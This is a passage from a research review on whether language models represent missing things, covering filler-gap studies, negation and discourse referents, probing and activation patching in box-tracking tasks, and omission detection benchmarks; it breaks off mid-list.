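These experiments are good evidence that language models keep track of a missing grammatical constituent. They also show a response to something that appears where nothing should be, which was hard to find in infants. But the model expects the absence of a phrase in a sentence. In "I know what the lion devoured yesterday", the gap after "devoured" is where a word for the lion's meal would go, though the meal existed and the speaker knows what it was.

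A word and a thing can each be missing without the other:

| | The toy is there | The toy is missing |
|---|---|---|
| No word is missing | The toy was on the stage, where the child had put it. | The toy was gone from the stage, where the child had put it. |
| A word is missing | The toy was on the stage, where the child had put. | The toy was gone from the stage, where the child had put. |

A model that has learned only that "put" needs an object would assign a low probability to the period after "put" in both sentences of the bottom row, even without any record of where the toy was. Filler-gap experiments compare the rows, whereas the infant experiments concern the columns.

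The contrast between "ate" and "devoured" makes the same point. The two verbs describe much the same situation, and both imply that something was eaten, but leaving out the object is ungrammatical only with "devoured". A response that depends on this difference is therefore a response to the verb's grammar.

Islands also separate grammar from the situation a sentence describes. "I know who the family bought the painting that depicted last year" is unacceptable, even though a family can buy a painting that depicts somebody and a speaker can know who that person is. When a model's expectation of a gap weakens in such a sentence, the change reflects a restriction on sentences that has no counterpart in the events.

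A filler also has a meaning. *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* acknowledges that "what" is, in meaning, the object of "devoured", but treats the dependency "purely as a licensing relationship". The later interventions work better when both sentences concern people or both concern things, which suggests that the internal state carries some information about what the filler refers to. But "who" and "what" already supply that information, and it does not tell the model which person or thing is involved, where it is, or whether it is still there.

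A researcher testing for a missing thing has to keep the grammar the same and change only what has happened to the thing. Sentences that presuppose the thing, such as "The child picked the toy up from the stage", allow this because they are grammatically complete whether or not the toy is still there.

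## Stories that say a thing is not there

After "John doesn't own a dog", the sentence "It has a red collar" is grammatical but odd, because there is no dog for "it" to refer to. A language model that keeps track of what exists in a story should therefore give the second sentence a low probability. Researchers first tested this with GPT-2 and GPT-3 on single sentences, and later work used whole stories. The results depend heavily on what the negated sentence is compared with. A story that denies a thing's presence and a story that never mentions it may lead to similar word probabilities, so a test needs both to show whether a model represents the absence.

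### Referring back to a dog that nobody owns

A discourse entity is a person or thing that a text has introduced and can refer back to. "John owns a dog" introduces a discourse entity for the dog, but "John doesn't own a dog" normally does not. One exception is "Mary didn't find a mistake. It was in the footnote," which makes sense if the writer has a particular mistake in mind.

Schuster and Linzen (2022), in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, tested whether GPT-2 and GPT-3 are sensitive to this difference. Let *R* be a sentence that refers back, such as "It has a red collar". Comparing the probability of *R* after each of the two contexts can be misleading, because a model may spread its probability differently in the two cases. For example, after "John owns a dog", a model might give most of its probability to one continuation, such as "and a cat", and only 0.002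 to *R*. After "John doesn't own a dog", there might be no dominant continuation, and *R* might get 0.004. *R* would then be twice as probable after the negation, even if it ranks well below other sentences there.

Schuster and Linzen therefore added a neutral sentence, *N* ("It is not a big deal"), in which "it" does not refer to a dog, so that it fits either context. They compared the share of *R* in the combined probability of the two:

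$$\frac{P(R \mid C_{\text{dog}})}{P(R \mid C_{\text{dog}}) + P(N \mid C_{\text{dog}})} > \frac{P(R \mid C_{\text{no dog}})}{P(R \mid C_{\text{no dog}}) + P(N \mid C_{\text{no dog}})}$$

If *N* has a probability of 0.0005 after the affirmative sentence and 0.016 after the negated one, the share of *R* is 0.8 after the first and 0.2 after the second, so the model passes. The surprisal of *R* is 2 bits lower than that of *N* when there is a dog and 2 bits higher when there is none, so the difference between the two differences is 4 bits.

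In Experiment 1, Schuster and Linzen wrote 16 base contexts and gave each one four contrasts:

| Contrast | Introduces a cake | Does not introduce a cake |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Michael baked a cake | Michael didn't bake a cake |
| Wanting | Michael baked a cake | Michael wants to bake a cake |
| Failing | Michael managed to bake a cake | Michael failed to bake a cake |
| Doubting | I know that Michael baked a cake | I doubt that Michael baked a cake |

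The models showed the expected pattern for almost all items with negation, wanting and failing, but were at chance with doubting. Ten people also judged each context by choosing the continuation that made more sense. Their choices matched the theory on every item with negation and failing, but less clearly with wanting and doubting. After "I doubt that Carla got a pet rat", for example, many people chose "It is very noisy at night", apparently because they read it as a reason for the doubt. The models' poor results with doubting are therefore hard to count against them, although the models did not match the human choices item by item either.

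Even the good results with negation have a simpler explanation. Sentences with "not" may often come before sentences like "It's not a big deal", in which "it" refers to no object. A model that had learned only this pattern would give *N* a larger share after a negation, and would pass the test without tracking whether the story contains a dog.

### Two nouns in the same context

Experiment 2 removed this shortcut by putting both kinds of clause into every context. After "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat", a model should give a higher probability to "The dog follows him wherever he goes" than to the same sentence about the cat. Both continuations follow the same context, so the comparison needs no neutral sentence, and general patterns in how text continues after "not" do not favor either noun.

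Schuster and Linzen also used continuations with the opposite answer, such as "The cat that he liked had been adopted by someone else". This sentence introduces a new cat, so it fits when the cat is the animal John doesn't own. The 16 base contexts, four contrasts, four orders of the nouns and clauses, and two kinds of continuation gave 512 items.

People chose the expected continuation for almost every item. On the sentences that refer back, all the models except the smallest GPT-2 did better than chance for three of the four contrasts, but only GPT-3 did so for the fourth, wanting. The GPT-2 models did worse on the sentences about a new animal, but GPT-3 was above chance for all four contrasts.

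A stricter score counts an item as correct only if the model is right for all four orders. Random, independent guesses would meet this standard for about 6% of items (1/16), and GPT-3 met it for just over half. The two smallest GPT-2 models gave the higher probability to the same noun in all four contexts for 52.3% and 43.8% of items, compared with 7% for GPT-3. In these cases, the smaller models preferred one noun regardless of what the story said about it.

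The models also made such mistakes in text they wrote themselves. Schuster and Linzen had GPT-2 XL and GPT-3 continue the same contexts with a sentence beginning with "The", and a linguistics student who did not know the purpose of the study marked what each sentence referred to. In 52.3% of cases GPT-3 referred back to the thing that existed, and in 21.1% to the thing that did not. The figures for GPT-2 XL were 43.8% and 22.3%. After reading that Chris had failed to knit a bag, for instance, GPT-3 added that the bag was not stuffed.

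### What later models do

*LIEDER* (Zhu and Frank, 2024) repeated the test with newer models, five from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and two later GPT-3 models. Each context mentions the same kind of animal twice, as in "John owns a dog but Mark doesn't own a dog", and the story ends up with zero, one or two dogs. The continuation is either "The dog is very cute", which needs exactly one dog, or "The dogs are very cute", which needs more than one.

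All seven models almost always gave the singular sentence a higher probability when there was one dog than when there was none. They did worse when John and Mark each owned a dog. For 75% of items, people judged the singular sentence worse in this case than after "John owns a dog but Mark doesn't own a dog", but only Llama 3 70B did better than chance on this comparison. The models improved significantly when the second clause said that Mark owned "a different dog". Zhu and Frank conclude that the models have learned that a singular "the dog" requires a single dog, but don't reliably treat a second "a dog" as a second animal.

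They also noticed that both the models and people preferred the singular sentence when the clause that introduced the dog came last. Zhu and Frank found a similar effect of distance in Schuster and Linzen's data, which may explain why those models were right for some clause orders and wrong for others.

The near-perfect result for a missing dog has two limitations. Zhu and Frank compared the probability of one sentence across different contexts, without a neutral sentence to correct for a difference in spread. More importantly, in linguistic theory, "John doesn't own a dog" introduces no discourse entity. A model with no record of a dog could therefore get a perfect score without recording that the dog is absent.

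The models in this test date from 2024 or earlier, and Zhu and Frank expected later ones to do better. *When Context Misleads* gives some more recent evidence, since its Dutch models responded to "again" when the story contained no earlier event. But higher scores on tests of this kind would leave the same question open, because every context mentions the dog.

### An event stated, denied or left out

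*Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference* (Hong, Ryzhova and colleagues, 2024) includes the condition that the dog sentences lack. The researchers wrote 21 short stories about everyday activities, each with an early event that makes a later one possible. In one story, Anne is baking a cake. In the first version she gets out the cake decorations, in the second she realizes that she doesn't have any, and the third does not mention decorations. In all three, she adds star-shaped sprinkles about 70 words later.

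The researchers timed 251 people as they each read three stories, one passage at a time. People took about 23% longer to read the passage with the sprinkles if the story had said there were no decorations than if it had mentioned getting them out, and about 19% longer than if it had not mentioned decorations. Reading times after the last two versions did not differ reliably, presumably because readers know that somebody decorating a cake will have something to decorate it with.

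Hong and colleagues measured each model's average surprisal on the words describing the later event. Of the 20 models, mainly the larger ones had higher surprisal after the denial than after the statement. The table compares both versions with the story that left the event out. The figures are changes in the logarithm of reading time or surprisal, so a positive number means slower reading or higher surprisal. Only the signs of the figures, not their sizes, can be compared between people and models.

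| | Early event stated | Early event denied |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | −0.52 | 0.08 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | −0.57 | −0.06 |
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | −0.43 | −0.15 |
| Vicuna-13B | −0.37 | −0.15 |
| GPT-3 (curie) | −0.46 | −0.23 |

All the models' figures for the stated event are reliable. For the denied event, only the figures for people and for curie are reliable, and curie's goes in the opposite direction.

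A test therefore has to separate "said to be absent" from "not mentioned". If Hong and colleagues had used only the stated and denied versions, text-davinci-003 would have looked much like a human reader, with surprisal about 80% higher after the denial than after the statement. Comparison with the third version, which doesn't mention the sprinkles, shows that nearly all of this difference came from the statement, which made the sprinkles more probable. The denial hardly lowered their probability. In people, nearly all of the difference came from the denial.

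The story that doesn't mention decorations corresponds to the neutral history proposed for the chicks. A model that has simply recorded no decorations should respond the same way to that story as to the one that says there are none, and text-davinci-003 roughly did.

### Why the models' result is still ambiguous

The denial names the decorations, and naming them may make sprinkles more probable even when the sentence says there are none. Hong and colleagues suggest this as an explanation for curie's result. Let *r* be the amount by which mentioning decorations lowers the surprisal of the sprinkles, and *n* the amount by which their absence raises it. Compared with silence, the denial then changes the surprisal by

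$$n - r$$

For curie this is −0.23, so *r* is larger than *n*, but *n* isn't necessarily zero. For text-davinci-003 it is 0.08, which could mean that both effects are close to zero or that both are large and nearly cancel.

A fourth version of the story could separate *r* from *n* by naming the decorations without saying whether Anne has any, as in "she wondered whether she had any cake decorations". Comparing this version with silence would estimate −*r*, and comparing the denial with this version would estimate *n*. The wording would need care, because wondering about decorations may itself suggest that they are missing.

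The models may also have missed the negation. Hong and colleagues checked this by asking whether the decorations were available to Anne. A newer model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, answered more than 90% of these questions correctly, while davinci-002 did very badly on the negated stories. They conclude that the larger models understood the denial but failed to use their knowledge of how such activities usually go. That is plausible, but they tested gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in place of the GPT-3.5 models in the table, which OpenAI had withdrawn. It may also have worked out the answer only when asked.

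In these stories too, readers have some expectation of the early event even when it is left out. After reading, people rated from 0 to 7 how sure they were that the event had happened, for example that Anne had got hold of some decorations. The average over all the stories was 6.41 when the event was stated, 4.85 when it was left out and 3.67 when it was denied. These ratings suggest a weaker expectation than the reading times do. A cleaner test would use an object that the activity does not call for, such as an umbrella in a kitchen, so that readers would have no expectation about it when the story doesn't mention it.

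The evidence also comes from only 21 stories. Hong and colleagues note that if they had corrected for the number of tests, the difference between the stated and denied versions would have been reliable for hardly any model except text-davinci-003. Most of the larger models showed a similar difference on TRIP, a bigger collection of plausible and implausible stories, but TRIP has no version that leaves the event out.

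### Words that belong together

The effect of naming the decorations is an example of word association, which Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2025), in *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation*, examined in German. They used existing experiments in which people read sentences while electrodes recorded their brain activity. One set of stories had the following pattern:

- John entered the restaurant. Before long, he opened the menu.
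- John left the restaurant. Before long, he opened the menu.
- John entered the apartment. Before long, he opened the menu.

"Menu" is expected only in the first story, but it is equally associated with the restaurant in the first two. The N400, a brain response about 400 milliseconds after a word, was stronger for the apartment story, but no stronger when John had left the restaurant than when he had entered it. The P600, a later response, was stronger in both stories where the menu was unexpected, once the researchers had corrected for its overlap with the N400. Krieger and colleagues therefore regard the P600 as the better measure of how unexpected a word is.

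They compared these responses with the surprisal of three language models. The smallest, with 176 million parameters, gave "menu" almost the same surprisal whether John had entered or left the restaurant. The difference was small in a model with 876 million parameters and clear in one with 13 billion. In another experiment, the text mentioned either stacking wood or watching a movie, and then somebody either sharpened or ate an axe. The verb affected surprisal more than the earlier mention of wood or a movie did in the two larger models, but not in the smallest.

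Larger models may therefore depend less on association, although the largest of the three was also trained on far more text. Even that model's surprisal did not reproduce the P600 results for the restaurant stories. Krieger and colleagues suggest that association or gaps in the models' knowledge of everyday events may explain this.

The restaurant stories also provide a control, since both versions contain the associated word and differ only in what John did. A stricter control keeps every word and changes only the order. In *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024) compared the surprisal of "served" in "which customer the waitress served" and "which waitress the customer served". The difference was smaller than when they replaced one of the nouns, and the smallest GPT-2 showed no sensitivity to the swap. The models did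 best when the form of the verb changed ("The hearty meal was devoured" against "was devouring"). Lee and colleagues conclude that the models probably relied more on cues from particular words than on who did what to whom.

A test of absence could use the same method. In one story a child puts the toy in the box and takes out the ball, and in the other the child puts the ball in the box and takes out the toy. Both contain the same words, but the toy ends up in the box only in the first. Because of the distance effect, the experimenter should reverse the order of the two actions in half of the stories.

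### Common words and habits of phrasing

Rare words have high surprisal in almost any context, so researchers learn little by comparing "toy" with "kettle" after a single story. In their test with Ali and the piano, Ivanova and colleagues therefore also score the opposite sentence, "The piano is left of Ali", after both turns. This way, a model that always prefers the same sentence earns only half the points.

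The link between accuracy and word frequency remained even after the researchers controlled for subject matter. The models also did worse on longer items. Changing the names and objects, which should make no difference, shifted some models' overall accuracy by up to 7 percentage points. A researcher should therefore repeat each story with several objects and use the same objects in every condition.

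Differences in the spread of probability are harder to see from the probability of one word. Entropy, the average surprisal over all the possible next words, gives a direct check:

$$H = -\sum_w P(w)\log_2 P(w)$$

Entropy is 1 bit when a model divides its probability equally between two words and 3 bits when it divides it equally among eight. Katz uses entropy to measure a model's uncertainty about its answer, but researchers can also use it to detect when a model spreads its probability much more widely after one history than after another. In that case, they need a neutral continuation like Schuster and Linzen's or two continuations of the same context. Schuster and Linzen raised this problem as a theoretical possibility and did not measure how often it happens.

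They did not measure the effect of typical phrasing after a negation either. The models did much worse in Experiment 2, where this shortcut no longer worked, but those contexts were also harder because they contained two nouns. The neutral sentence can make the problem worse, since "It's not a big deal" is natural to write after a failure. One remedy is to put a negation in every context, as Experiment 2 does. Another is to convey the absence in different ways, as some of Hong and colleagues' stories do when a character forgets her sunscreen or buys drinks instead of popcorn. If the surprisal of the missing thing rises however the absence is conveyed, a habit connected with the word "not" is unlikely to be the explanation.

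### Whether surprisal explains too much

Hong and colleagues and Krieger and colleagues both draw on surprisal theory, which holds that the effort of processing a word increases in proportion to its surprisal. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, argues that this makes no falsifiable prediction unless researchers first constrain the language model. The theory claims that the difficulty *d* of a word *w* in context *c* is

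$$d(w \mid c) = -a\log q(w \mid c) + b(c)$$

where *q* is some language model, *a* is a positive constant and *b* depends only on the context. But for any pattern of difficulty, it is possible to construct a model that fits:

$$q(w \mid c) = \frac{e^{-d(w \mid c)}}{\sum_{w'} e^{-d(w' \mid c)}}$$

Suppose only "doll" and "kettle" can come next, with difficulties of 2 and 5. The formula gives them probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05, and their surprisals, using natural logarithms, differ by exactly 3. If readers had instead found "doll" harder, the formula would have produced a different model that fitted equally well. (Cotterell adds a mild technical condition, so that the model's sentences are certain to end.)

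*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) trained models on people's reading times for sentences that mislead the reader at first. The trained models' surprisal reproduced the reading delays these sentences cause, which ordinary models underestimate.

Cotterell says that researchers used to avoid the problem by assuming that the right model is the one that best predicts ordinary text. If that were true, models that predict text better should also fit reading times better, but as models grow, the fit improves only up to a point and then gets worse. Cotterell proposes choosing the model on independent grounds, such as what is known about the limits of human memory.

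The argument does not affect the basic use of surprisal here. When researchers want to know what text-davinci-003 expects, *q* is text-davinci-003, so they cannot adjust it to suit the result. The sprinkles could have been more or less probable after the story denied them than when it didn't mention them, and for curie they were more probable.

If researchers try 20 models and one matches the human pattern, the match means little unless they had a reason to choose that model beforehand. Researchers run a similar risk when they infer from surprisal that a model represents absence. Almost any set of surprisals is compatible with such a representation if its influence on the next word can be as strong or as weak as the data require. Researchers who propose one should therefore say in advance how it will affect surprisal in each version of the story.

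*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* suggests another way to make surprisal theory testable, by requiring that the sentence structures the theory assumes, and their probabilities, exist in the reader's brain. Similarly, a language model would be required to have the record of absence in its activations. This is easier to check in a model than in a person, because researchers can read a model's activations directly and change them.

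## Objects taken out of a box, seen from inside the model

Tang and colleagues searched language models' activations for a record that something is absent, using short texts in which objects go into boxes, come out again or move between them. They found a signal that marks an object as removed, and when they erased the signal, the models named the object again. But the signal is tied to the object, not to the box it came out of, so a model may treat a toy as gone from everywhere when it has only been taken out of one box.

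### Seven boxes and a list of changes

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, devised the boxes task. A text gives the contents of seven boxes and then up to 12 changes, and the model has to complete a sentence about what one of the boxes now contains. In the wording that Tang and colleagues use, a text might read:

> The ball is in Box 0, the key is in Box 1, the clock and the toy are in Box 2, the lamp is in Box 3, the brush is in Box 4, the cup is in Box 5, the coin is in Box 6. Put the pen into Box 1. Remove the toy from Box 2. Move the ball in Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the

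The model should continue with the key, the pen and the ball. If the last sentence were about Box 2, the model should list the clock but not the toy.

Kim and Schuster wanted a task in which no single word reveals the answer, because an earlier result had depended on such words. In 2021, Li, Nye and Andreas trained a probe to read the contents of seven beakers of colored liquid from the activations of two language models, and it was right about 75% of the time. But Kim and Schuster found that 62.7% of the beakers were still in their initial state. Another 24.9% had become empty. These cases matter most for the question of absence, but an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" often revealed the final state by itself. On the remaining 12.4%, the probe was right only 3.1% of the time.

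On the boxes task, GPT-3 mostly repeated the initial description. GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) gave the exact contents of a box in more than 25% of cases even after seven changes to the box, and GPT-4 did considerably better. Kim and Schuster suspected that training on computer code caused the difference, and *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) supports this with results from more models.

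Tracking objects in more natural stories requires neither training on code nor a large model. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* found human-level accuracy in a model with 410 million parameters. Two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters were almost always right, while people answered between 75% and 79% of the questions correctly. But these questions are about where an object is, so a model can answer them by finding the latest location given for the object. To answer a question about what is in a box, it must also leave out the objects that have been removed.

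### One box or all seven

A reader might update a mental picture of all the boxes after each sentence, or wait for the question and then look for the sentences about the relevant box. Tang and colleagues tested for both strategies in CodeLlama-13B, a model with additional training on code, and in Llama-3.1-70B. They trained a separate set of probes for each of the 100 possible objects, using the activations at the final "the", just before the model names an object.

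| Probe | What it has to determine | Accuracy in CodeLlama-13B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scene | Which of the seven boxes the object is in, or that it is in none | below 0.3 | about 0.12 |
| Queried box | Whether the object is in the box that the last sentence names | near 0.9 | about 0.5 |

These figures cover only objects mentioned in the text. A third kind of probe detected with high accuracy whether an object had been mentioned at all, so some information about the whole scene is present, but it is not sorted by box. Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models assemble the answer when the question arrives, rather than keeping track of what is in each box as they read.

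The contrast between 0.3 and 0.9 exaggerates the strength of this evidence. If a mentioned object is equally likely to be in any of the seven boxes, a probe that always answers "not in this box" is right about 86% of the time. Comparing the same kind of probe at different points in the text is more informative, and it shows that the contents of a box become much easier to read when the model needs them. At the final "the", the probes found 63% of the objects that were in the queried box, and 57% of the objects they placed there were correct. These figures were 36% and 9% at the box number just before it, and 29% and 13% at the box numbers in the earlier sentences.

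Tang and colleagues also checked whether the model applies the changes one by one in successive layers, the stages of computation each word passes through. If so, the earlier contents of a box should be easiest to read in earlier layers and the final contents in later ones. They found no such order, which suggests that the model combines the relevant sentences in parallel. Small models trained specifically to track rearrangements do combine changes from layer to layer, so the architecture allows it.

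The probes found no running record of what each box holds, but the models could store one in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The models also did poorly in the setting the researchers probed, which included no worked examples. For boxes whose contents had changed once, CodeLlama-13B gave the exact contents in 5.1% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 28.8%. With two worked examples, Llama-3.1-70B's figure rose to 91.3%. A model that does the task well might keep a better record than these probes found.

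### Why copying activations suits absences badly

Researchers usually find out how a model does something by activation patching. They run the model on two texts, copy activations from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes as they predicted. This works well for objects that somebody puts into a box. When Tang and colleagues copied activations from a text with the objects in a different order, CodeLlama-13B named the objects at the corresponding positions in the original text. The model therefore finds an object partly by its position among the items. *Mixing Mechanisms* reports that lookup by position becomes unreliable in the middle of a long list.

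Removal is harder to study this way because the experiment succeeds when the model doesn't produce a particular word. If a copied activation makes "toy" less likely, it may have transferred the information that the toy is gone, or it may only have disrupted the model's record of the toy. When an object is added, the model has to produce one specific word, which rarely happens by accident. The second text is also harder to write for a removal, because changing the objects often leaves an instruction to remove something that was never there.

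Tang and colleagues nevertheless tested removal by copying activations that should have made the model remove a different object according to its position. This worked in only about 15% of cases at most.

The researchers also left empty boxes out of most experiments, because a model cannot correctly continue "Box 2 contains the" with "nothing". The results therefore concern boxes that have lost one thing and still contain another, not empty boxes, which are the closest equivalent of the empty stage. CodeLlama-13B had particular trouble with empty boxes, and its accuracy after one change rose from 5.1% to 12.6% when they were left out.

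### The remove tag

Tang and colleagues first compared the scores that a model computes for each object as a possible next word, with and without a sentence removing one object from a box. Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects, sometimes including the removed one, so the removed object's score alone would have been misleading. But its score rose less than the others did, so it fell in the ranking. It also fell in the ranking, though by less, when the sentence removed it from a box that the question was not about. The same pattern appeared in two models without code training, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, but not in Llama-2-7B.

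This suggested that the model marks the object itself, so the researchers looked for the mark with a three-way probe. For each object and box, the probe had to classify the object as never in the box, still in it, or removed from it. These classes correspond to the infant's three possible states while the screen is up.

The probes did well at two points in the removal sentence, the object's name and the box number ("toy" and "2" in "Remove the toy from Box 2"). But a probe at "toy" can succeed by detecting that the sentence began with "Remove", so its accuracy shows little about tracking. It matters more whether the model uses the removal information, which the researchers call a "remove tag".

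To find out, they erased it. Let *h* be the activations at one word and let the rows of *B* be perpendicular directions of length 1 that together span the probe's weights. The new activations are

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - B^{\top}Bh$$

This removes everything the probe could read and leaves the rest unchanged. The researchers did this one layer at a time, using 100 texts that the model had originally completed correctly. When they erased the tag at "toy" in an early layer, the model often named the toy again and still named the objects that belonged in the box. When they erased it at "2", the model still left the toy out of its answer. It also did so when they erased the tag there in several layers or pushed the activations toward "is there".

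The probe had been most accurate at the box number. The model therefore contains a readable signal that combines the object with its box, but relies on one that concerns the object alone. The result was nearly the reverse for an object that somebody puts into a box, where erasing the signal that the object is there worked best at the box number.

The tag also stays in the sentence that describes the removal. Tang and colleagues trained other probes to read, at each later box number, the state of every combination mentioned so far. Their accuracy was close to chance, which was one third. Later sentences don't contain an updated list of what has been removed, so the model has to look back at the removal sentence to answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* describes a similar process in stories about what characters can see. The model generates a marker for whether one character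 is visible to another, then uses it to retrieve what the observed character knows.

### Three failures that the tag predicts

In the original boxes task, no two objects have the same name. A model that treats a removed toy as gone from every box will therefore always be right about it. Tang and colleagues saw that this strategy should fail in three situations that the task did not include:

- The toy is in Box 3, and the text says to remove the toy from Box 0. The question is about Box 3.
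- There is a toy in Box 0 and another in Box 3, and the text removes the one in Box 0. The question is again about Box 3.
- The text removes the toy from Box 1 and then puts it into Box 0. The question is about Box 0.

The model should name the toy every time. With 300 texts for each situation, the results were:

| | Toy left out, CodeLlama-13B | Toy left out, Llama-3.1-70B | Errors fixed by erasing the tag, CodeLlama-13B | Errors fixed by erasing the tag, Llama-3.1-70B |
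|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed from a box that lacks it | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two toys with the same name | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Removed and put back | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

CodeLlama-13B also makes many mistakes on ordinary texts, but far fewer of this kind. In ordinary texts with one removal, it named 83% of the objects that remained. The repairs are also good evidence that the tag caused many of the errors, although Tang and colleagues report only the best layer for each situation, which raises the figures somewhat.

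The first situation provides the least convincing evidence, despite its high error rates. A person told to remove the toy from Box 0 might assume that the writer had confused the boxes and meant the toy in Box 3. Without results from human readers, it is unclear how many of these answers are mistakes. That explanation doesn't apply to the situation with two toys, because the instruction makes sense as written. Llama-3.1-70B still left out the wrong toy in more than a quarter of those texts.

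When the toy was put back, CodeLlama-13B often ignored the order of events, but Llama-3.1-70B did so in only 1% of texts. That is about three texts, too few for its 50% repair rate to be meaningful. If the tag always suppressed the word "toy", the larger model would have made many more errors, so a later sentence can override the tag in that model.

### Whether the tag represents an absence

The remove tag partly qualifies as a representation of absence. It distinguishes an object that somebody took out from one that the text never mentioned, and the model's answer depends on it. In the stories with denied cake decorations, it was uncertain whether the model made this distinction, because researchers had only surprisal as evidence.

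The tag marks the toy as removed but does not record that Box 2, in particular, no longer contains it. A story with one toy and one box would not reveal this omission, because the toy is gone from both the box and the story. The chick experiments have a similar problem, since a chick might register that the cylinder had left without representing the space behind the screen as empty.

There is some evidence that the models track which box an object was removed from. An object fell further in the ranking when it was removed from the queried box than when it was removed from another. Tang and colleagues think a box-specific mechanism probably exists but is too weak to override the general one.

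It is also unclear whether the tag records a fact about the toy or only makes its name less likely. One test would be to ask how many objects are in Box 2, since the answer doesn't include the word "toy". If the tag records that the toy has gone, erasing the tag should raise the answer by one. However, a result from Tang and colleagues gives a reason to expect that it won't. When they erased the signal at the name of an object that somebody had put into a box, CodeLlama-13B usually still named the same number of objects, but one of them was wrong. They suggest that the model tracks the number of objects separately from their identity.

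### When the probe does the tracking

*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) gives a clear example of a probe that computes the answer itself instead of finding it in the model. The texts describe people who move between rooms, pick things up and put them down. If Mary picks up a football and walks into the garden, the football is in the garden too, even though no sentence says so. A linear probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model, found the right location for only 42.0% of objects. Liu then built a decoder that tracks each person's location and each object's holder from sentence to sentence and combines them by a fixed rule, and this decoder was right 98.1% of the time.

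This is weaker evidence than it seems that the model keeps track of the story, because the decoder could track the objects without the model's processing. When Liu gave the same decoder only the input embeddings of the current sentence, which are the vectors that represent its words before the model processes them, its accuracy was 98.5%.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a different control, in which the probe is trained on randomly assigned labels. If it learns these almost as well as the real ones, its accuracy reflects its capacity to memorize. This control would not have detected the problem in Liu's study, because the decoder had tracked the events correctly and had not memorized anything. To claim that a model represents a missing toy, a researcher needs both controls and evidence that changing the activations changes the answer.

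*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used random labels in studying information that a model has but does not use. In the paper's dialogues, a person repeatedly changes a preference, for example from a gluten-free diet to a Mediterranean one, and the model has to give the latest preference. When Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old preference, a probe at that point still gave the current one an average probability of 84.8%. With random labels, the figures for Qwen and a Llama model were between 3.2% and 6.4%.

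An old preference, like a removed toy, is difficult because the words that introduced it are still in the text and the model has to keep them out of its answer. Guo and colleagues trace the errors to attention, the process by which a model draws on earlier words. If four old preferences and the current one receive equal attention, the old ones together receive 80%. Shifting attention toward the current preference in Llama-3.1-8B corrected 395 of 467 such errors. This supports the view that the model mainly has trouble selecting the right information when it answers, rather than retaining it.

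### Evidence from newer models

CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B date from 2023 and 2024, and later models may work differently. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on logs in which 2,048 operations moved items among 16 slots. Given the full log, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state correctly and Opus answered 18, though nine of Opus's other responses hit the length limit. Given only the final state, both models answered all 40 correctly, so the difficulty was in working out that state from the log. A model that reliably kept track of the slots as it read should not have made these errors, but one that did so unreliably could have, so we can't tell from the scores how the models track changes. The questions were also about what is in a slot, not what is missing from it.

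Some newer models, called hybrids, have both attention and a recurrent state, a fixed-size summary that they update with each word. The recurrent state looks better suited to keeping track of a situation as it changes. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested two hybrModels, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. After the model had read a text, they kept either the stored information that attention uses or the recurrent state, reset the other, and asked a question.

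With only the recurrent state, the models could not retrieve even one item from a short list. With only the attention store, they kept between 64% and 98% of their normal accuracy. But they followed instructions about which language to answer in mainly when they kept the recurrent state. Resetting one component puts a model in an unnatural condition, but each component had the same role when the two were taken from different texts and combined.

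The recurrent state is particularly unlikely to record that an object is missing. Afendulev and colleagues found that, after a list of words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", models with only this state tended to wrongly accept "sleep" as a word from the list. They also accepted "sunlight" after reading "sunflower" and "moonlight". A state that does not reliably distinguish items that were present from similar ones cannot reliably show that a particular item is missing. However, Afendulev and colleagues did not remove any objects from their lists or use probes to see what else the state contains.

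*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) also points to retrieval. It describes a mechanism that links entities to new partners when the model retrieves them. A model that writes out its reasoning can also keep a record in the text, for example by listing what every box contains after each change. That record could state that the toy is no longer in Box 2. Tang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning helps because it divides the task into shorter stretches, so the signals have less time to fade. To find out what a model represents before it has written anything, researchers still have to examine its activations.

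## Models asked directly what is missing

Anyone can ask a model what is missing from a document, even without access to the model's activations. This task is called omission detection. In 2025, models did surprisingly badly at it, even when given the complete document for comparison. Later results show that scores depend heavily on how researchers set up the comparison, and that a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean the model failed to detect the absence.

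### A document and its shortened copy

Fu and colleagues built AbsenceBench from 4,302 poems, number sequences, and lists of code changes from GitHub. They deleted about a tenth of the lines or numbers and gave the model both versions. For example, a sequence that begins 117, 121, 125, 129 becomes 117, 125, 129. The prompt describes a student who is reciting the sequence and may have missed some numbers, and the model has to list the missing numbers, in this case 121.

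The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where *TP* is the number of missing lines the model names, *FP* the number of lines it names that are not missing, and *FN* the number of missing lines it fails to name. The score penalizes a model that lists too much. If a tenth of the lines are missing, a model that copies out the whole original will name every missing line but score only about 18%.

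The average scores of the 14 models ranged from 14.7% to 71.2%. These are some of them:
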